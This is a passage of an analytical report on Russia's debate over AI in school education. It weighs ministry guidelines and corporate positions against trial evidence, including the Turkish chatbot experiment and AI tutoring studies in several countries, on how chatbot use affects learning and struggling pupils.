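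### Sber's interest

Sberbank (Sber) and Yandex both make AI and helped found Digital Economy. In the report, Olga Tsukanova, who manages Sber's partnerships with universities, makes the bank's case. She contrasts students who treat AI as a source of ready answers with those who use it to test hypotheses and look for other approaches. She argues that if AI takes over routine work, education can focus on dealing with uncertainty, asking unusual questions and making responsible decisions. Experts at Sber's corporate university add that teachers are becoming less a source of knowledge and more a guide to AI.

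A bank that sells AI has an obvious reason to want teachers to be guides to it. Daria Kozlova, Yandex's director of education, argues against bans and says openly that Yandex sees its role in developing AI products for education. Both companies could still be right, but neither comment recommends a remedy the companies cannot sell, such as an oral exam or an essay written by hand in class. Digital Economy's own text is better on this point because it describes teachers who use both, and it also warns that large technology companies could gain too much influence over what schools teach.

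Sber is not the ministry's opponent either. Gref taught the open lesson on AI with Kravtsov, and Tsukanova's distinction between two kinds of student is much the same as the ministry's distinction between two kinds of AI use. They differ more sharply over how central AI should be to a lesson, and the bank's argument on that question also serves its own interest.

### A law degree without a thesis

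The Sochi institute of RUDN University has dropped the final thesis for its bachelor's students in law because of AI, RIA Novosti reported on 1 July in *RUDN Branch in Sochi Drops Law Graduates' Final Papers because of AI* (2026). Elena Legostaeva, the acting dean of law, said that neural networks can analyse masses of court decisions in minutes, form a legal position and structure a text of 60 to 80 pages. She called it "a road to nowhere" to demand routine text that a machine produces instantly. The institute's director, Alexander Petenko, denied that he was making things easier for students. He said he was raising the standard, and that the degree would now certify that graduates can think like lawyers.

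Both comments appear in Govorit Moskva's *RUDN's Sochi Branch Abolishes Diplomas for Future Lawyers because of Neural Networks* (2026). The headline uses *diplom*, which in everyday Russian can mean either the thesis or the degree certificate. In *Not "Relief" but a Higher Bar*, in Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Belova (2026) reports that the students will still sit state exams and get degrees, and that the change applies for now to those who entered in 2024 and will graduate in 2028. The Pskov news agency PAI, in *A Russian University Abolishes Thesis Defences because of AI for the First Time* (2026), says it also applies to the 2025 and 2026 intakes.

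Belova adds that the institute has not yet chosen a replacement for the thesis, promising only something "modern and technological". Petenko's claim about a higher bar is therefore a promise, and nobody can check it on graduates before 2028. The institute may also have dropped the more useful half of the thesis, the defence at the end, where examiners question the author and a chatbot can't take the student's place. Melnikova (2026) reports in Izvestia's *How AI Is Changing Education* that other universities are bringing back oral exams because of neural networks. According to RT's *Universities Should Assess Students' Own Contribution to Work with AI* (2026), Stanislav Kudzh, the rector of the technical university MIREA, wants universities to assess a student's own contribution to work done with AI and expects this to require more complex testing.

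Legostaeva's argument also applies poorly to schools. A law firm may need a 60-page analysis, and if software can supply it, there is less reason to train people to write one from scratch. But a grade 7 essay on *Taras Bulba* is valuable only for what the pupil learns by writing it, even if a chatbot can write one too.

### Teachers' time and pupils' basic knowledge

Rebuilding lessons around AI takes time that teachers may not have. Questioning each pupil in a class of 28 for two minutes takes 56 minutes, longer than a normal lesson. At five pupils a lesson, a teacher needs six lessons to question the whole class. Digital Economy concedes that schools give teachers neither clear guidance nor tools against copying, so teachers work out their own methods in their own time. The September guidelines fill part of that gap.

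On workload, it argues that AI will save teachers time. It cites a McKinsey survey of 2,000 teachers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Singapore, who spent an average of 11 hours a week preparing lessons, and an estimate that technology could halve this. The survey did not cover Russia, and teachers who follow the ministry's rules would use some of the time saved to check what AI produced. More importantly, shorter preparation would not make lessons longer. Teachers could use the extra time to read drafts and invent better tasks, but they would still have to fit most oral questioning into class.

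The other objection is that younger pupils have to remember some facts before they can question a chatbot's answers. A child who doesn't know roughly what 30 × 40 is will not notice when an answer is ten times too large. Digital Economy's own evidence supports this objection. In its summary of the Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon survey, workers who were confident in their own knowledge checked AI's output more carefully, and the researchers advised strengthening that knowledge. That advice is hard to reconcile with the organisation's recommendation to teach pupils to work with AI instead of having them memorise facts.

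The best reply is to redesign lessons by age. Young pupils would learn to read, write and calculate without AI, and teachers would rebuild assignments around it only once pupils could judge its answers. Kopytova's first-attempt rule applies the same idea within a single task, and many of her "make" tasks need no AI. But supporters of redesign who accept this are close to the ministry's position on grades 1–4, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about later grades.

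### Where the positions differ

| Question | Ministry | Restrictive side | Redesign side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–4 | AI only with the teacher's help | Losev wants parents to limit access and names no age at which they should stop | Digital Economy sets no minimum age |
| Homework | Keep it; AI from grade 5 with permission | Keep it, and have children do the hard part themselves | Change the task, or mark how the pupil reached the answer |
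| Exams | No AI | No separate demand | Test reasoning and the checking of AI's answers, not only the result |
| Struggling pupils | Tasks at different levels, which teachers may prepare with AI | Losev treats difficulty as part of learning and makes no exception for them | Individual programmes and AI tutors that ask leading questions |

The two positions differ most over struggling pupils. A general limit on access would take help away from those who need it most if AI tutors really help children who have fallen behind. But if these children are the most likely to copy, Losev's advice would protect them better than anyone else's. Which position serves them better may depend on whether the AI gives hints or finished answers, and on whether hints preserve learning that finished answers destroy.

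Both positions also depend on what adults can manage. Parents and teachers would have to be able to reduce children's use of AI, or teachers would have to judge thirty pupils' reasoning in the hours they have. It is also unclear how much pupils must know before checking a chatbot's answers becomes useful practice. If they don't know enough until grade 8 or 9, most of the rebuilding would have to wait until then.

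## Whether unsupervised use makes pupils learn less

In the most informative trial with schoolchildren so far, pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved far more practice problems than pupils without AI, but then scored 17 per cent lower in an exam they took alone. This supports the one belief nearly everyone in the Russian debate shares, that copying from AI harms learning. It gives much weaker support to Kravtsov's claim that a whole education system is degrading.

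### How a finished answer could do harm

Suppose a grade 7 pupil has ten equations for homework, and the first is 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She has to remember how to expand a bracket, collect the terms with x on one side and keep track of the signs. She may get a sign wrong, notice that her answer doesn't fit the equation and go back over her work. Psychologists have found that people remember a rule better after recalling it than after reading it again, so by the tenth equation she will probably need less effort and make fewer mistakes.

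A chatbot can solve a linear equation and show every step. If a pupil copies the solution, she hands in correct work without having recalled anything, and her homework mark goes up. A week later the test contains 5(x + 2) = 3x − 4, and she has to expand a bracket unaided for the first time. Her teacher had seen ten correct solutions from her, so he had no reason to go over the topic again.

Psychologists use the term *cognitive offloading* for handing a mental task to a tool. Much of it is harmless. Someone who writes a shopping list, for example, only misses a little practice at remembering groceries. Offloading harms a pupil's learning when she hands over the skill that the exercise is meant to train.

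Putin has suggested that pupils may also stop wanting to learn. Tatar-inform's *Putin Points to the Danger of Thoughtless Use of AI in Education* (2026) reports his conversation on 26 November with an Indian schoolboy, who said it was important to teach people to think rather than memorise. Putin replied that a young person may not even want to memorise. If he is right, the harm would build up, because a pupil who has lost the habit of trying would practise less even on days without a chatbot. But he described this loss of motivation as a threat and offered no data.

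Digital Economy cites researchers at SBS, a Swiss business school, who surveyed and interviewed 666 people. They concluded that growing dependence on AI weakens critical thinking, mainly through offloading, or letting AI do the thinking. But surveys can't establish that offloading causes the harm, because the heavy users may have been weaker critical thinkers to begin with. An experiment is better evidence.

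### A mathematics trial in Turkey

Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and their co-authors ran such an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023, with nearly a thousand pupils from about fifty classes in grades 9–11. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a 2024 working paper, first reported the results, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2025. Kopytova, the Russian school head who wants pupils to attempt work before turning to AI, was probably referring to this trial.

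An early version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes the procedure. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics. The teacher began by going over a topic the class had already studied and solving examples on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems. At the end they took an exam without books or laptops, in which every problem closely resembled one they had just practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

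Only the practice differed between the groups. The school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers allotted whole classes to one of three conditions:

- Pupils in the control group had their textbook and notes, and no AI.
- Pupils in the "GPT Base" group also had a laptop with a chat program built on OpenAI's model GPT-4. It worked much like ChatGPT, except that it already had the text of the problem and an instruction to help as a tutor.
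- Pupils in the "GPT Tutor" group had the same program with *tutoring guardrails*, which are settings that make a chatbot give hints and questions instead of finished answers. Its hidden instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem, the mistakes that teachers expected and advice on how to respond to them.

The table gives average scores out of 100. The score for each chatbot group is the control group's average plus the effect the researchers estimated for that chatbot group. Their estimates account for pupils' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders, year groups and sessions.

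| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot with guardrails | 64.5 | 31.7 |

In practice sessions, pupils using the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and pupils using the chatbot with guardrails scored 127 per cent higher. But in the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 5.4 points, or 17 per cent, lower than those who had practised without AI, a fall that a teacher who saw only the practice work would miss.

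The standard deviation in the control group was 27.7 points, so the effect size is about −0.2. That would put the middle pupil in the ordinary chatbot group ahead of about 42 per cent of the pupils without AI. The estimate is fairly imprecise, and its margin of error allows for a true loss of between about one and ten points.

The pupils who had guardrails scored 0.4 points below the control group, a gap small enough to be due to chance. So the guardrails removed nearly all the harm, but these pupils learned no more than those with a textbook, despite scoring more than twice as high in practice. Practice scores were a poor guide to learning in both chatbot groups.

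Pupils in the trial were partly supervised. Teachers wrote the problems, the school permitted the chatbot, and a teacher and another member of staff stayed in the room to stop pupils from opening other websites. But the adults did not control what pupils asked the chatbot to do. This raises a concern about the Russian ministry's September guidelines, which rely on the teacher's permission. If a grade 9 teacher permitted a chatbot for "further explanations" but did not check how pupils used it, the result could be the same as in Turkey. The loss in learning might be larger at home, because no adult is watching, or it might be smaller, because a pupil can revise again before the test.

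The control group in Turkey also had no answer key. A chatbot probably does less additional harm than it did there to Russian pupils who would otherwise copy worked answers from a book or website. It does more harm to those who used to do the work themselves and have stopped.

### Why the exam scores fell

The fall may have occurred because the chatbot taught pupils wrong methods, or because pupils used it as what the researchers call a "crutch" and skipped the thinking. The first explanation was a serious possibility in 2023. Bastani and colleagues put each of the 57 practice problems to the ordinary chatbot ten times, and it gave the right answer only 51 per cent of the time. It made logical errors in 42 per cent of its answers and arithmetical errors in 8 per cent. They used the message that pupils had sent most often, "What is the answer?", which suggests that many pupils were using the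 chatbot simply to get answers.

The researchers concluded that pupils learned less mainly because they relied on the chatbot, rather than because it gave them wrong answers. If wrong answers had been the main cause, pupils should have done worst on the exam problems that matched the chatbot's mistakes, but its logical errors made no clear difference in the exam. They did affect scores during practice. The chatbot raised pupils' scores by about 36 points on a problem it always solved correctly, but that gain disappeared on one where it always made a logical error.

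This is good evidence for the crutch explanation, but not proof. In the same analysis, the estimated exam loss on topics where the chatbot was always right was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. There was also weak evidence that the chatbot's arithmetic errors carried over into the exam.

The guardrails addressed both problems at once by giving the chatbot the correct solutions and telling it to withhold them, so we can't tell which measure protected the pupils. The difference matters to schools because an instruction to give only hints takes a minute to write, while the teachers in Turkey had to prepare solutions and typical mistakes for every problem. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring under rules that forbade supplying answers, offers some support for the hints-only instruction. It concludes that the educational value of AI may depend less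 on the model than on the rules and teaching methods around it.

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with guardrails did no better than the control group but thought they had. Pupils' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is helping them. More than three quarters of the students in the Higher School of Economics survey that Digital Economy cites said AI saves them time on their studies. They are probably right, but if they save that time by practising less, they may also learn less.

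### Essays and brain activity

In the most famous study on this subject, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab divided 54 adults into three groups, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. The participants attended several sessions over four months and wore electroencephalography (EEG) caps, which recorded their brains' electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

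The ChatGPT group had the weakest neural connectivity in networks that serve memory, attention and planning, according to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on how they offload thinking. Connectivity is how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. These participants also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without help. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

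The EEG results mostly confirm that people who have a chatbot write an essay for them think less about it at the time. Lower connectivity during a task is not damage. Poor recall is closer to a loss of learning, since a pupil who can't remember the argument of an essay on *Taras Bulba* the same afternoon has gained little from it.

The lingering effect would be the most serious finding, but it is based on the fewest people. Only 18 participants took part in the final session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The evidence that a habit persists after people stop using ChatGPT therefore comes from nine people, which is a very small group.

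In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticised the study's small sample, its EEG analysis and inconsistencies in its reported results. They also said the procedures were not transparent enough, questioned whether others could reproduce the analyses, and suggested more conservative readings of some findings. A small sample is a particular problem with EEG because researchers compare signals between many pairs of electrodes, and some differences will appear by chance.

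Russian accounts have exaggerated the study's findings. Digital Economy presents the study as confirmation that students' critical thinking suffers when they use AI, but the team measured brain activity, the language of the essays and what participants remembered of them. None of these measures tests critical thinking, and no schoolchildren took part.

In a simpler experiment, students wrote an essay with or without ChatGPT and then rated their mental effort, strategic thinking and investment in the task. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT reported less engagement. People can probably judge their effort better than the Turkish pupils judged their learning, but the ratings don't measure what the students knew a month later.

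### Results over a longer time

The Turkish pupils took each exam right after practising, whereas Kravtsov is worried about a habit that lasts for years. The best evidence on that from 2026 is in *PAUSE*, which analyses 3.2 million interactions with an online adaptive tutor, a program that chooses each exercise based on a student's earlier answers. The records cover ten years, starting long before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, students spent much less time on problems that AI can easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions that tested what they had retained.

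This seems to be the June 2026 working paper *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which FutureEd's *From the Field* describes without giving the size of the data set. The two accounts are best treated as one piece of evidence. Rismanchian, who discussed the paper with FutureEd, feared that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science. The worry is reasonable, but the paper's evidence concerns word problems.

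The study has two advantages over a survey. Supervision kept AI out of the later questions, so those questions measured what students could do alone. And the pandemic or a general loss of motivation can't easily explain why students spent less time on problems that AI can solve, because either should have affected other problems too. But the researchers did not decide who used AI, and a drop in study time is only indirect evidence that students were using it. FutureEd cautions that one study is not enough to establish whether AI is harming learning or by how much.

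In some experiments, students who were free to use AI scored higher on a test straight afterwards, and they had mostly asked it to explain concepts. In others, students tended to let the chatbot do their work when they had the choice, and some of them learned less. These results fit the difference between the two chatbots in Turkey. The damage seems to come from asking for the answer, which is also the easiest thing to ask for when a pupil has a lot of homework left in the evening.

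A stronger test would be to let randomly chosen classes use chatbots for homework for a whole school year, forbid it in the other classes, and examine all the pupils without AI at the end. This would be very hard to run because pupils in the other classes would use chatbots anyway, which would make any effect on learning look smaller than it is.

### Newer chatbots and younger pupils

Pupils now have access to much better models than the GPT-4 of 2023. When a chatbot got half of a school's practice problems wrong, pupils had some reason to check its answers, and copying sometimes gave them wrong ones. Current models rarely fail at school algebra, so they will mislead fewer pupils, but copying from them also produces right answers more often. If the crutch explanation is right, the harm may therefore have grown. A pupil in 2023 also had to type in the question and copy out the reply, and the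 homework agent that Losev complained about could do both for the pupil.

Some evidence suggests that the model's quality matters less than one might expect. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found no significant difference in effects between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed more than the older version could do. The length of use made no significant difference either. But the studies were about higher education, and both versions are now old, so this is only a modest reason to expect the Turkish result to hold for current models.

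Age may matter more. The pupils in Turkey were roughly 14 to 17, while Kravtsov and Gref questioned children in grades 5–7. Younger children are worse at noticing when they don't understand something, so they are less likely to ask a chatbot for an explanation when they need one. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, a conceptual paper on primary mathematics, makes a similar point about children failing to question what a chatbot tells them. The argument from age is a plausible one for the ministry's strict rule in grades 1–4, but it rests on developmental psychology rather than a trial with children that young.

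### Putin and the olympiads

Putin said on 5 October that those who do not use AI had shown better results in various olympiads and contests, Rutkovskaya reported for Vesti. Olympiads are competitions in school subjects, and in Russia the winners of the most important ones can enter university without the usual entrance competition.

RIA Novosti's one-sentence news flash, *Putin: Children Who Do Not Use AI Show Better Results* (2026), gives a broader version, attributing the finding to "studies" without mentioning olympiads. Neither outlet names a study or a country, or gives any figures. Bastani, Kosmyna and their colleagues did not measure olympiad results, so their work can't be the source. Without a named source, nobody can check who counted as not using AI. If practically all pupils use it to some degree, as Kravtsov believes, the non-users must be a small and unusual group.

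The comparison could be accurate without showing what effect AI has. Imagine a school district with 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 love mathematics. Each enthusiast has a 20 per cent chance of winning an olympiad prize, each of the other pupils has a 1 per cent chance, and AI has no effect on anyone. Suppose half of the enthusiasts avoid AI because they enjoy solving problems themselves, while only 100 of the other 900 pupils do.

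| | Enthusiasts | Other pupils | Prizes expected | Share who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use AI | 50 | 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 7.3% |
| Use AI | 50 | 800 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 2.1% |

The pupils who avoid AI win more than three times as often only because a larger share of them are enthusiasts; AI has not affected the results. Successful pupils may also use AI less because they solve hard problems easily and need less help. And prizewinners may be reluctant to tell an interviewer that a chatbot helped them prepare.

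Putin may still be right, because contestants work without a chatbot, as the Turkish pupils did in their exam, and anyone who had prepared by copying solutions would probably do badly. A fairer test would compare pupils who use AI with pupils who don't, matched on their results in the previous year's olympiad, and see who improved. A training camp that assigned access to AI at random would be better still. Even then, the result would apply to exceptionally able children, who are a poor guide to a grade 7 class struggling with brackets.

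Putin's general warning about thoughtless use, which Rutkovskaya reported from the same meeting, is better supported. The fall in the Turkish exam scores is evidence for it, if "thoughtless" means asking AI for the answer.

### A pupil, a country and a system

Kravtsov's warning combines claims about individual pupils, about average results and about the education system, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

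There is fairly good evidence that unsupervised use can make individual pupils learn less. The Turkish trial is strong evidence that, over a few mathematics lessons, teenagers who practise with an ordinary chatbot can learn less than those who practise without one. The tutor records suggest that the loss can last. It is still uncertain how large the loss is over a whole school year, and whether it is similar in literature or history, where there is often no single answer to copy.

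Showing a fall in a country's average results requires different evidence, because the effect on the average also depends on how many pupils copy, in how many subjects, and what they did before. If half of all pupils used chatbots as the Turkish pupils did and their results fell by 0.2 standard deviations, while the other half were unaffected, the average would fall by 0.1 standard deviations. The fall would be smaller if some of the users had already been copying from other sources. This is a rough illustration, but it shows that harm to many children could be hard to see in national figures. Average marks in Russia's state exams are an imperfect measure of the trend, because the exams change and so does the share of pupils who stay on to grade 11. International tests are designed to compare results over time, but they cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes in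 a country's schools.

"Degradation" of the system is the hardest claim to support. If it means that marks no longer reflect what pupils know, the Turkish practice scores show how this can happen in a single lesson. To show that this has happened in Russia, the ministry could compare pupils' marks for the year with their results in supervised exams, before and after chatbots became common. If marks have risen while exam results for similar pupils have stayed level or fallen, marks have become a less reliable measure of what pupils know. Schools already record marks electronically and the state holds the exam results, so the comparison would need little new testing. Kravtsov said "we see" the fall in quality, but he gave no such figures.

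On 5 October Putin also warned against a society split between an "intellectual elite" that has learned to think and people who fall behind it, according to Tatar-inform's *Putin Supports the Creation of a Neural Network in Education but Points to AI's Risks* (2026). In Turkey, both chatbots narrowed the spread of scores during practice, because weaker pupils gained most. In the exam the spread was about the same as without AI, so weaker pupils had neither caught up nor fallen further behind. Four sessions are far too few to rule out the split Putin fears, which could develop over years if some children have parents who make them attempt the work first and others have only the chatbot.

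## Whether AI can help pupils who fall behind

AI tutoring has raised pupils' results in several trials, but in two of the largest, stronger pupils gained more than weaker ones. The clearest gain for pupils who were already behind comes from a trial in which the AI advised human tutors and did not write to pupils itself. This evidence supports using AI as a teacher's assistant, as Kravtsov hopes, more than giving struggling pupils a chatbot.

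### Kravtsov's method, step by step

Kravtsov's method, as Rutkovskaya reported it, is to set tasks at different levels, present material in different forms and skip no topics. He did not explain how a program would choose the right level or how anyone would know that a pupil had caught up. A complete method needs about five steps. Suppose a grade 6 pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5.

1. *Diagnose the gap.* He has added the tops and the bottoms. The program asks him for 1/5 + 2/5. If he answers 3/10, he doesn't understand what the bottom number means. If he answers 3/5, he only needs to learn about common denominators.
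2. *Choose a task.* He gets 3/5 right, so the program shows him a bar of six squares and asks him to colour half of it red and a third of it blue.
3. *Give a hint.* He colours three squares and then two, but doesn't know what to write. The program asks how many squares the whole bar has, and leaves it to him to write 5/6.
4. *Check without help.* He works out 1/4 + 2/3 on paper with the program closed, and does a similar sum a week later. The answer is 3/12 + 8/12 = 11/12.
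5. *Move on or go back.* If he is right both times, he goes on to subtraction. If not, the program looks for an earlier gap, perhaps in his times tables.

Kravtsov describes the second step, and his wish that pupils skip nothing implies the first and the last. He doesn't mention testing pupils without AI help, although the Turkish trial showed that practice scores can badly mislead a teacher.

A good teacher can do all this for one child, but not for six at once while twenty others wait. This is the best argument for giving part of the job to software, and the evidence for it predates chatbots. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes an after-school programme in India that used software adapted to each pupil's level. Over four and a half months, the programme raised results by 0.37 standard deviations in maths and 0.23 in Hindi. Weaker pupils in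 the programme gained about as many points as stronger ones, while weaker pupils outside it learned almost nothing.

A newer trial tested the effect of task choice alone. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes 770 high-school students who were learning the programming language Python with an AI tutor. For some, an algorithm chose each problem to suit the student, while the others used the same tutor with a fixed sequence of problems. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the end-of-semester exam, with no extra teaching time. The gain is modest, but it is direct evidence for "tasks at different levels". It is weaker evidence that the approach would help a twelve-year-old learn fractions, and the average gain does not show how the weakest students did.

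### Four school trials and their supervisors

Researchers have tested fuller versions of the method in schools. For *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues worked with a school district in the southern United States. De Simone and colleagues ran the World Bank's programme in Nigeria. Google worked with the maths platform Eedi on *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) and with the organisation Fab AI on *Teaching with Gemini* (2026).

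| Country | Pupils | Use of AI | Who supervised | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,013 in grades 3–6, all below grade level in the state test | Online maths tutoring over seven weeks | A human tutor, who held every conversation | 66% passed the test at the end of a lesson, against 62% |
| Britain | 165 aged 13–15 | Online maths tutoring in class over seven weeks | A human tutor, who approved or changed every AI message | 66.2% solved the first problem of the next topic, against 60.7% with a human tutor alone |
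| Nigeria | 759 who took the final test, mostly aged 15 | Twelve after-school English sessions of 90 minutes | A trained teacher, who walked round the computer room | 0.24 standard deviations higher in English |
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Half of all maths lessons for eight weeks | The maths teacher, who planned and led the lesson | 0.26 standard deviations higher in maths |

The American trial is the only one of the four restricted to pupils who had fallen behind. Wang and colleagues gave the tool to a random half of the tutors. When a child made a mistake, the tutor could press a button, see three suggested replies, and edit or ignore them. Tutors with the tool asked pupils to explain their reasoning more often and wrote empty praise such as "Good job" less often. Pupils of the lower-rated tutors benefited most, with their pass rate rising from 56 to 65 per cent. The tool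 cost about 20 dollars per tutor a year.

Wang and colleagues found no significant gain in maths scores at the end of the year. A gain would have been hard to detect, because the same child might have a tutor with the tool one day and a tutor without it the next. A bigger problem for Russian schools is that the comparison group also had human tutors. The gain of four percentage points is what AI added to existing tutoring, so a school without tutors could not get the same gain by spending 20 dollars on the tool.

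Still, this trial is the closest to what the September guidelines let Russian teachers do. A grade 6 teacher who has explained common denominators twice without success could ask a chatbot for three other explanations and choose one. The boy struggling with fractions would not need an account, and the teacher could leave his name out of the request.

In Britain, pupils got help only after answering the first question on a topic wrongly, so the results cover only pupils who were stuck. They fit Kravtsov's description of children who are slow to grasp "this or that topic", although some may have been good at maths in general. After a pre-written hint, 65 per cent answered correctly on the second attempt, compared with 91 per cent after help from a human tutor and 93 per cent after help from the AI under a tutor's supervision.

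On the next topic, the AI's advantage over a human tutor alone was 5.5 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to 12.4, so the two may be equally good. Both did better than the written hints, after which 56 per cent solved the new problem. Eedi had also done the diagnosis in advance, by linking each wrong answer in its multiple-choice questions to a known misunderstanding, and the AI received that information. A chatbot that a pupil opens at home doesn't have this information unless the pupil can supply it.

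The tutors sent about three quarters of the AI's messages unchanged or almost unchanged. When they stepped in, they most often changed the pace, because some children lost patience with one question after another. One tutor described a child who had the answer and wanted to leave while the AI kept asking why. Guardrails that only allow hints keep the AI from giving pupils finished answers, but a struggling pupil may give up before the hints work, and a tutor is better placed to notice when that is about to happen.

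### Chatbots in the classroom

In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, pupils wrote to the chatbot themselves, usually two to a computer, with a teacher in the room. The Nigerian programme used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4 at the time. Teachers had three days of training and began each session with a prepared prompt for the chatbot to act as a tutor. Pupils then asked their own questions while the teacher kept them on the topic.

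The fairer figures from the trial by De Simone and colleagues are 0.24 standard deviations for English and 0.21 for the schools' own end-of-term English exam, which covered much more than the programme did. The larger figure often cited, 0.31, is for the whole test, which included questions about AI and digital skills that only the programme had taught. The comparison group had no after-school sessions, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of eighteen extra hours of English with a teacher in the room, which would probably have helped without it.

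Many pupils also dropped out of the study. Of the pupils who won a place, 64 per cent took the final test, compared with 50 per cent of those without a place. The effect stayed positive when the researchers recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing pupils, but leaving out the largest school halves the overall effect to 0.16. San Martin and Sajid (2025) reviewed the calculations in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* for the World Bank and reproduced every table and graph. This rules out calculation errors but not bias from the missing pupils.

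In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils used the chatbot during part of their ordinary maths lessons, so it did not add teaching time. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose which classes would use Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that leads pupils through a problem with questions. An outside company set and marked the tests. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large.

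Pupils in Ghana had the least supervision. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports that they worked on their own with a maths tutor called Rori for two half-hour sessions a week, with teachers there mainly to solve technical problems. De Simone and colleagues put the effect at 0.36 standard deviations. The final test covered number skills and algebra from grades 3 to 5, close to the "basic knowledge" that Kravtsov wants AI to build. The researchers assigned whole schools, five to Rori and six to the comparison group, so one unusually good school could have changed the result. Even here adults chose the program and the time, so none of these results is evidence about a pupil using an ordinary chatbot alone in the evening.

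Expressed as years of schooling, the chatbots' effects were 1.5 to 2 years in the Nigerian trial and 1.2 to 1.7 in the Sierra Leonean one. These figures don't carry over to Russia. They are large because pupils in many poorer countries learn little in an ordinary school year, so a small rise in scores equals a lot of schooling. De Simone and colleagues also predict that a full year of sessions would produce gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, an effect that hardly anything in education has. Their prediction assumes that later sessions would help as much as earlier ones.

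Kravtsov also expects pupils' motivation to rise. Teachers in Sierra Leone said that children hurried to the lessons with Gemini, but novelty could explain this over only nine weeks. *Efficient ≠ Good*, by the psychologist Kirschner, discusses a study of real schools in which pupils found courses less enjoyable, interesting and important after their teachers received access to AI. Motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, while average exam results did not change significantly. In that study the teachers used the AI, as the September guidelines mostly intend.

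### Stronger pupils gained more

In Sierra Leone, the benefit was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each additional standard deviation of maths skill a pupil started with. If a pupil who started at the average gained the average benefit, a pupil who started one standard deviation higher gained about 0.45 standard deviations. A pupil who started one standard deviation below the average, behind roughly five in six of the others, gained almost nothing, about 0.06.

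The results in Nigeria were similar but better for weaker pupils. Pupils with higher earlier marks gained more, as did those from better-off families, but De Simone and colleagues found a significant benefit at every starting level. *From chalkboards to chatbots*, the World Bank's public account of the programme, says that it "benefited all students, not just the highest achievers". This is accurate, but someone who read only that sentence would probably assume that the gains were equal.

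Kravtsov said AI could help a struggling pupil understand a topic. He did not say it would close the gap with the rest of the class, so this does not necessarily count against him. The evidence from Nigeria supports his claim, and the evidence from Sierra Leone barely does. But a school that gives everyone the same chatbot to help its weakest pupils should expect its strongest pupils to move further ahead.

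Copying is unlikely to explain why weaker pupils gained less in Sierra Leone. Pupils mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5 per cent of the conversations by volume, and the guardrails worked, with just 2 per cent of Gemini's messages giving a solution outright. *Teaching with Gemini* suggests that motivation, reading and digital skills may have held the weaker pupils back, and says that a more accurate or more personal AI will not fix this by itself.

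The questions pupils ask are probably part of the reason. A pupil who half understands fractions can ask why the bottom numbers have to match, while one who is lost types "I don't get it" or copies in the exercise. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who asked a chatbot for hints later scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on problems without AI than people who asked for answers. The first group may have been more able already, but that would fit the same explanation, since abler pupils would then be the ones who ask for hints.

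Weak pupils are also worse at judging the AI's answers. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI study materials in a university course, calls this the "judgement burden" and predicts that AI will favour stronger students whenever students have to check its output themselves. If a tutor checks the material first, weaker students should benefit too. Even a correct explanation can be too hard, and a pupil who can't tell that it is written at a grade 9 level may decide that he is stupid.

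The third difficulty is getting weak pupils to use the help. Attendance in Nigeria was higher among pupils with better earlier marks. The Sierra Leone team had expected low use, because voluntary take-up of new educational tools often stays around 5 per cent, and it credits teachers with much of the team's success. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports an experiment with 318 university students, in which those who engaged little with the AI made no significant gains and in some cases did worse than students without it.

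Differences in family income could add to this in Russia. Digital Economy expects a market in which families pay a subscription for AI tutors built on good teaching methods, while cheap imitations just give answers. Children whose parents can't pay for lessons would then get the kind of chatbot that did harm in Turkey. A free state model for schools could prevent that if it worked as a tutor.

All three difficulties are smaller when an adult uses the AI to help the pupil, instead of the pupil using it directly. In the American trial, the tutor asked the question, judged the suggestion and decided when to use it, so the child only had to think about the maths. The same AI would probably help weak pupils less without that adult, although no trial has compared the two arrangements directly.

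### The dispute over averages

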